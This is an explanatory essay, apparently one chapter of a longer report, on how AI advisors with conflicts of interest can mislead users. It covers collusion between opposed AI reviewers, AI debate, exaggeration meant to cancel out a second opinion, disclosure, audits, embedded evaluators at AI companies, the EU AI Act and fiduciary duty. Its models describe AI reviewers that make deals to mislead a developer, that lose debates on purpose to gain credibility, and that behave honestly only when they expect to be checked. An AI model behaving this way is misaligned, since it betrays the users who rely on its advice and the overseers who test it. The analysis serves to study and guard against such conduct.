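The condition can fail when no advisor represents one side. If one of the three drug companies has no AI system, the other two systems' average payoff favours their own drugs over the missing one by 0.15. The smallest possible ε is then 0.075, and the doctor may end up 0.15 below the best result. On some questions, every company in the market may share the same interest. For example, every AI company gains when developers rely more on AI, so their systems may all be biased against hiring a human reviewer.

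Collina and colleagues also suggest that biases might cancel by chance if every company tries to build an aligned system and their errors are random and independent. They prove that enough such systems will satisfy the condition. For a decision with two actions and two states, and payoffs between 0 and 1, their formula requires 254 independent systems to be 95% sure that the plain average of the systems' payoffs is within 0.1 of the user's for every combination of action and state. The formula is cautious, so fewer might be enough, but there are far fewer than 254 leading companies.

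Their errors may not be independent either. Systems trained on similar data with similar methods could all overrate the same kind of component. If every reviewer overvalues a release by 0.2, any weighted average of their valuations will also be 0.2 too high, however many reviewers there are.

Opposed advisors can also make deals if they differ in which components matter most to them. A deal over a single component can't benefit both, because one loses what the other gains. Suppose the developer reviews 1,000 payment components and 1,000 display components, and 300 of each are ready. The pro-release reviewer gains 3 from releasing a payment component and 1 from releasing a display component. The pro-hold reviewer gains 1 from holding a payment component and 3 from holding a display component. If they compete, the developer releases the 300 ready components of each kind.

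Suppose they agree instead that the pro-hold reviewer will keep quiet about payment components and the pro-release reviewer about display components. The developer then releases 600 payment components, half of them unready, and no display components. Each reviewer gains 900 on one kind of component and loses 300 on the other, for a net gain of 600. The developer's average falls from 0.3 to 0. The theorems don't rule this out, because equilibrium only means that no advisor gains by changing its policy alone, and here both change together.

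A developer can make deals between the reviewers harder by keeping them from communicating and not telling either one which components the other will see. But systems that reason alike might settle on the same arrangement without communicating.

### Judging a disagreement

If opposed reviewers disagree about every component and offer no proof, the developer has to decide whose argument is better. Suppose the developer sides with the right reviewer with probability j, whether or not the component is ready. Acting on that judgement averages j − 0.7, just as following a single reviewer that might always lie averaged λ − 0.7. The disagreement therefore helps only if the developer judges correctly more than 70% of the time. In the *TASTE* study, experts reached 77% accuracy on the clearest research proposals, which would be worth 0.07 here, out of a possible 0.3. The best AI judge's 60% would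 be worth nothing.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way to raise that accuracy. Two AI systems take turns arguing about a claim, and a human picks the winner. Each system is rewarded only for winning, so one gains what the other loses, as with the zero-sum scores for forecasters described earlier. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which would make honesty the best strategy.

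Whether that is true depends on the question. One line of code can refute a reviewer that falsely claims a function is never called, but if the false claim is that a design will cause trouble in a year, the reviewer may be able to answer every objection with another plausible argument. Collina and colleagues recount that Jonah Brown-Cohen and co-authors analysed this mathematically in 2024 and 2025, asking which problems give an honest debater a winning strategy that needs only limited computing power, when the judge can consult human judgement only a limited number of times. Such proofs identify questions that debate could settle in principle. They don't show how often a real judge picks the right side, which determines whether debate helps in the release decision.

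A debater wants the judge to name it the winner, whereas the advisors in Collina and colleagues' model want to influence what the user does. An AI system that gains from releases might deliberately lose debates about trivial components if losing made its later arguments more convincing.

### Advisors that offset a second opinion

An advisor that expects its client to ask another AI can change its advice in advance. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models a client who starts with their own estimate, receives the advisor's recommendation, sometimes consults a personal AI assistant, and takes a weighted average of the results. The advisor can predict what the assistant will recommend, perhaps by asking the same product, but doesn't know whether the client will consult it.

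Let r be the number the advisor wants the client to choose, m the client's initial estimate and P the assistant's answer. Let g be the weight the client gives the advisor relative to their own estimate, t the assistant's weight relative to those two combined, and q the chance that the client consults the assistant. The advisor's best recommendation is

r + (r − m) ÷ g + Δ(r − P),

where Δ = (1 + 1/g) × qt ÷ ((1 − q)(1 + t)² + q).

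The middle term corrects for the client's own estimate, and the last term offsets the assistant's advice. Suppose the right share of users is 0.5, and the developer and their assistant both estimate it correctly. A reviewer wants the share to be 0.62, and the developer gives every source equal weight, so g is 1 and t is 0.5.

| Chance that the developer consults the assistant | Reviewer's recommendation | Choice without the assistant | Choice with the assistant |
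|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.74 | 0.62 | – |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| 100% | 0.86 | – | 0.62 |

A developer who always consults the assistant gets no benefit from it, because the reviewer exaggerates just enough to cancel the assistant's honest advice. A developer who consults it half the time gains slightly, with an average squared error of 0.0138, compared with 0.0144 without an assistant. The error would have been 0.0104 if the reviewer had kept recommending 0.74, so the reviewer's adjustment removes most of the benefit.

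With these weights, the reviewer ends up furthest from its target when the developer consults the assistant 60% of the time. It also does worse when it can't predict the assistant's answer. A second opinion therefore protects the developer more if the reviewer doesn't know whether the developer will get one or what it will be.

The advisor succeeds only if the client averages the numbers without asking how the advisor chose them. A developer who knew the reviewer's strategy could work backwards from 0.86. The advisor may also be exaggerating to help. If it wants the client to reach the truth and the assistant is wrong, exaggerating in the opposite direction brings the client closer to the right answer.

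Liu and Sinchaisri tested the helpful version with 69 people, who made forecasts for a university course assignment. The researchers wrote the recommendations in advance and presented them as coming from a city's official AI system or a personal AI assistant. When people saw both, the estimated weights in their final forecasts were 0.35 on their own initial forecast, 0.37 on the official system and 0.28 on the assistant. In some rounds, the two recommendations were equally far from the truth, on opposite sides, so their average was exactly right.

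People's average error was 24.9 in those rounds and 30.3 when the official system's advice was unadjusted. The difference could easily be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from 15.4 points better to 4.5 points worse. Part of the error probably remained because people still gave some weight to their own forecasts, which the adjustment didn't account for. The official system's goal was accuracy, so the result doesn't show how well a self-interested advisor would do.

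Small obstacles also kept people from getting a second opinion. In some rounds, participants had to type a code within a few seconds to see the assistant's recommendation. They succeeded in 51% of rounds with a four-character code but in only 25% with a ten-character one. Of the 69 participants, 20 did not see the recommendation in any of these rounds. The rounds came in a fixed order, so fatigue or the particular tasks may explain some of the decline.

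## Disclosure of interests, audits and legal duties

A developer can't see how a company trained its AI reviewer, what hidden instructions the reviewer follows or who has paid for a favourable recommendation. The company knows these things, and outsiders can make it disclose some of them, inspect the model themselves or make the company pay damages for bad advice.

### What disclosure should do

Disclosure is the standard remedy. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah write in *The Limits of Transparency* that disclosure is the one constant across policies on conflicts of interest. The obedience constraint does not protect a developer who is mistaken about the policy behind a recommendation, and disclosure is meant to restore that protection.

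Suppose the reviewer always recommends release and the developer believes its recommendations are honest. The developer then releases everything and averages −0.4. A developer who learns that the reviewer gains from every release, and reasons correctly, ignores the recommendations and averages 0. Disclosure prevents the loss but does no more, because the developer still doesn't know which components are ready.

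When a developer and a reviewer nearly agree, disclosing the reviewer's bias can hurt the developer, even if both are rational. Suppose the developer is choosing what share of users should get a component, and the reviewer wants a share 0.12 above the right one. If the developer trusts the reviewer's numbers completely, the average loss is about 0.013. Disclosure raises the loss to 0.035, because only a vague report is credible once the developer knows about the bias. With a bias of 0.40, disclosure lowers the loss from 0.117 to 0.083, because the developer stops listening to the reviewer.

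A developer who tries to subtract the bias can also end up worse off. If the reviewer expects a full correction, it adds 0.24. A developer who subtracts only 0.06 then makes a choice that is 0.18 too high. Away from the ends of the scale, that is a loss of 0.032, more than twice the loss of 0.014 before disclosure.

### Advisors who exaggerate more after disclosure

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that human advisors exaggerate more when their conflict of interest is disclosed. In the experiment, 147 students served as advisors or estimators, and the estimators judged the value of six jars of coins. Advisors examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators read one advisor's suggestion and saw the jar for about ten seconds from a distance. Estimators were paid more for accurate estimates, as were some advisors, but other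 advisors were paid more when the estimate was high. In one group with this conflict of interest, a note in large bold type under the suggestion disclosed it.

| What advisors earned money for | Average suggestion | Average excess over the advisor's own private estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | $16.48 | Within $1 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| High estimates, disclosed | $24.16 | More than $7 |

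The jars held $18.16 on average. Students tended to underestimate the amount, so the undisclosed advice was only $2 too high, while the disclosed advice was $6 too high. Estimators who knew about the conflict therefore had to discount the advice by $4 more to offset the extra exaggeration. Cain and colleagues conclude that people generally discount biased advice too little, even after disclosure.

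The researchers suggest two reasons for the extra exaggeration. Advisors may exaggerate more to offset the discount they expect estimators to apply to their advice. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, an effect called moral licensing. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both mechanisms in later experiments.

Only the strategic reason clearly carries over to AI. If a company trained a sales chatbot on purchases by customers who had seen a disclosure, training would reinforce whatever arguments overcame their suspicion, even if the chatbot had no sense of guilt.

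### Why warnings don't correct the advice

Even when the advice stays the same, people find it hard to correct for a known bias. Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes an experiment in which 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States. More accurate answers improved their chances of winning $100. Each student first saw a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low, along with one of four warnings. Two warnings identified the direction the source was trying to push them, one described the suggestion as random, and one was as vague as typical small print. The suggestions strongly influenced the answers, and the choice of warning made no significant difference.

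To use a disclosure, people have to work out how much the conflict of interest has affected the advice and adjust for it. Cain argues that they often misjudge the effect because they picture deliberate corruption, when much bias is unintentional. Patients may accept that conflicts affect doctors in general but rarely imagine that their own doctor is affected. Disclosure can even increase trust by making the advisor seem open, or pressure people to help the advisor earn the money.

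People may also miss the disclosure. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, gave 179 people a chatbot with no adverts, unlabelled adverts or labelled ones. Of those shown labelled adverts, 49% didn't notice any. Several people asked the chatbot about the adverts instead of opening the disclosure, which is risky if the chatbot has an interest in the answer.

Participants found answers with unlabelled adverts more credible and helpful than answers without adverts, but labelling the adverts made the chatbot seem less trustworthy. A company that labels its adverts may therefore be trusted less than a competitor that doesn't, which is a reason to make labels compulsory.

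According to Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, some researchers argue that feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce the harmful effects of disclosure. Cain and Banker reply that the experiments in which disclosure worked well often made it unrealistically clear that the advisor was lying on purpose. In the AI experiments described earlier, neither a bank's disclosed interest nor "Sponsored" labels clearly reduced the chatbot's influence. The developer most needs to know how often the reviewer recommends releasing a component that isn't ready, and those disclosures left out that kind of information.

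### What companies promise about their models

A company can try to remove the conflict of interest itself. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public rules for how its models should behave, includes promises of this kind. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes OpenAI's commitment never to use hidden instructions to deliberately make OpenAI's own products, such as ChatGPT, less objective. It also states the company's intention to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, similarly rules out manipulation and hidden agendas.

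If a company fully kept such promises, its reviewer would have no commercial reason to favour release, and the truth-telling constraint would be much easier to satisfy. But OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Training can lag behind the rules or accidentally teach the wrong behaviour. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new situations, like the reviewer that is honest only when it expects someone to check.

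OpenAI tests its models against as many of its rules as possible, using a few examples for each. It reports broad improvement over time, although the comparison slightly favours newer models because the tests use recent rules. The tests measure answers, so they can't establish whether revenue played a part in training. OpenAI describes its promise about revenue as going beyond directly measurable behaviour. It also notes that the rules cover the model, not the entire product.

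Many people use OpenAI's models through other companies' products, and Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* reported that OpenAI forbids those companies to present an AI as neutral while secretly pushing an agenda. Such a rule needs enforcement, since Greubel and colleagues presented their chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, as neutral, and it promoted whichever fund its instructions named.

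### What an auditor can check

Some biases are visible only across many recommendations. Cain recounts that US stock analysts issued about six "buy" recommendations for every "sell" in the early 1990s, and that the ratio was 50 to 1 by the end of the decade. Less than a month before the energy company Enron filed for bankruptcy in 2001, 11 of the 16 analysts who covered it still rated its shares "buy" or "strong buy".

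An auditor can test the AI reviewer on components whose readiness is already known. Suppose the reviewer passes one in five unready components at random. A developer who tries three unready components has a 51% chance of seeing only correct "hold" recommendations. An auditor who tries 50 has about one chance in 70,000 of missing the problem. Rarer errors require more cases. If the reviewer passes one unready component in 100, an auditor needs to test about 300 unready components for a 95% chance of catching at least one error.

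An auditor with access to the company's systems can also test the model on the same components with and without the hidden instructions, or compare the old and new versions of the model on them. If the share of unready components that pass rose from 5% to 20%, for example, the auditor would detect a change that no user could see in a single conversation.

Testing only the finished model has limits. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that serious problems can arise while a company is still using a model internally, and that the risk depends partly on the company's controls. The model may also recognise that it is being tested. Evaluators who work inside the company can look for these problems in training records and the model's written reasoning.

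An audit shows the developer what the reviewer's policy is and whether it stays in force. This brings the reviewer closer to commitment, but commitment alone doesn't make advice useful. Even if an auditor confirmed that the reviewer followed the 3/7 policy, the developer would still average 0. To help the developer, the audit must also set a standard. If the reviewer could pass no more than one in 20 unready components and still passed every ready one, the developer would average at least 0.265.

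### How much access evaluators have

In October and November 2026, two leading AI companies announced that outside evaluators would work on their premises. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their reports. But the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

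In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also states that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

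Transluce has six weeks, while Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The table compares both groups' terms with those of METR's first report under the Anthropic arrangement. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Evaluator and company | What the company can keep out of the report | What the evaluator can still say |
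|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Any non-public information | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Non-public information, and all results about models that OpenAI uses only internally | Whether the restrictions affected its conclusions, and what access OpenAI refused |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affected its conclusions, and whether OpenAI declined to confirm what employees had said |

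METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much these limits can matter. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other AI developers move faster. Readers therefore have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

The right to report a redaction helps, because a reader at least knows that the company has withheld something. How suspicious the reader should be depends on how often the company has an innocent reason for withholding things. Suppose 70% of an evaluator's findings are reassuring and the company removes every worrying one. If it also removes 10% of the reassuring findings to protect trade secrets, a missing finding has only a 19% chance of being reassuring. If it instead removes 60% of the reassuring findings,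 the chance is 58%.

The evaluators also need to be independent. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, failed to correct or expose its false accounts, and by 2000 many accounting firms earned more from consulting than from auditing. OpenAI does not pay Transluce for its work, but it covers Transluce's computing costs, approves its staff and decides whether to grant further access. The full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work, since it mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers.

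None of the announced assessments focuses on whether a released chatbot favours a sponsor. Transluce's comes closest, because it will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and manipulation.

### The European ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act prohibits certain kinds of manipulation outright. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, covers an AI system only if three things are true:

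- It uses subliminal techniques, which people aren't conscious of, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

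The ban would often not cover advice that is accurate but selective. The one-in-five policy leads the developer to release some unready components, but a developer who knows the policy is better informed with the advice than without it, so it is hard to argue that the reviewer has impaired their ability to decide. That argument is stronger if the policy is secret. If a reviewer secretly passes 60% of unready components, a developer who trusts it will be certain that a passed component is ready when the true probability is only 0.42.

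The European Commission's non-binding guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which they describe as open about the system's aims, supported by relevant and accurate information, and respectful of people's freedom to decide. The shopping assistant that asked only about the sponsored headphones' strength fits little of that description, even if it never says anything false. That alone doesn't make it illegal, because all three parts of the test still have to apply.

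The requirement of significant harm excludes many everyday cases. Few people would suffer significant harm from a slightly worse pair of headphones, or from losing the few pence at stake in the fund experiment. But with real savings, Greubel and colleagues point out, small differences in annual fees can add up to a large loss over 30 years or more. The same chatbot might therefore be legal when it recommends headphones but illegal when it recommends a pension.

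Proving a violation may also be difficult. If the model learned the manipulation in training and nobody designed it, it is unclear whose purpose the word "purposefully" refers to. A regulator wouldn't have to prove that the company intended the harm, but would still need evidence of the technique. That evidence would probably have to come from an audit, because selective advice can look normal in any single conversation.

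### Duties to act in the client's interest

Some human advisors have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put the client's interests first. A client who complains that an advisor broke this duty doesn't have to show that the advice was manipulative. If the duty applied to the release decision, the reviewer would not be allowed to recommend releasing an unready component for its own gain.

General-purpose chatbots don't have this duty. IBTimes UK's *MIT Professor Warns AI Can Give Financial Advice* reports that Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT, believes AI has the knowledge to replace human advisers but can't suffer the same consequences for its mistakes. Lo argues that without personal liability, the principle of putting clients first has "no teeth". Sebastian Benthall, a researcher at New York University's law school, says the question of who is responsible is unresolved.

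Consumer law forbids companies to deceive their customers, so IBTimes UK is too sweeping when it says that the companies behind the leading chatbots legally owe their users nothing. A firm registered as an investment adviser in the United States also owes its clients a fiduciary duty, even when it delivers its advice through software. That duty falls on the registered firm, so it doesn't extend to an ordinary chatbot that answers a question about pensions.

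The gap affects many people. In a survey that Greubel and colleagues cite, 54% of 836 UK retail investors had used AI to get investment information. A poll in the IBTimes UK article found that 66% of Americans who had used generative AI had asked it for financial advice.

Not all human advisors have a fiduciary duty. In the United States, their obligations depend on whether they are registered investment advisers, stockbrokers or insurance agents. A federal rule that would have covered more advice on moving retirement savings failed after the Trump administration stopped defending it in court. A duty of loyalty also can't correct an honest mistake. For example, Greubel and colleagues cite research showing that some financial advisors themselves buy the same costly products that they recommend to clients.

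Liability could still change an AI company's incentives. Suppose the company gains 1 from every release and pays damages D whenever a component that its reviewer recommended turns out to be faulty. If the reviewer thinks the component is ready with probability q, the company gains on average from a recommendation to release only if

1 − (1 − q)D > 0, or q > 1 − 1/D.

Damages of 1 would exactly cover the developer's loss, but the company would still gain from recommending any component with some chance of being ready. With damages of 2, it gains only when q is above 0.5, as the developer would want. If only one faulty release in ten led to a payment, the damages would have to be 20.

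Damages can be set too high. If the company had to pay 10 for every faulty release, it would gain from recommending a release only when the component was more than 90% likely to be ready. It could have its reviewer say "hold" for the rest, and the developer would lose many releases that were worth the risk.
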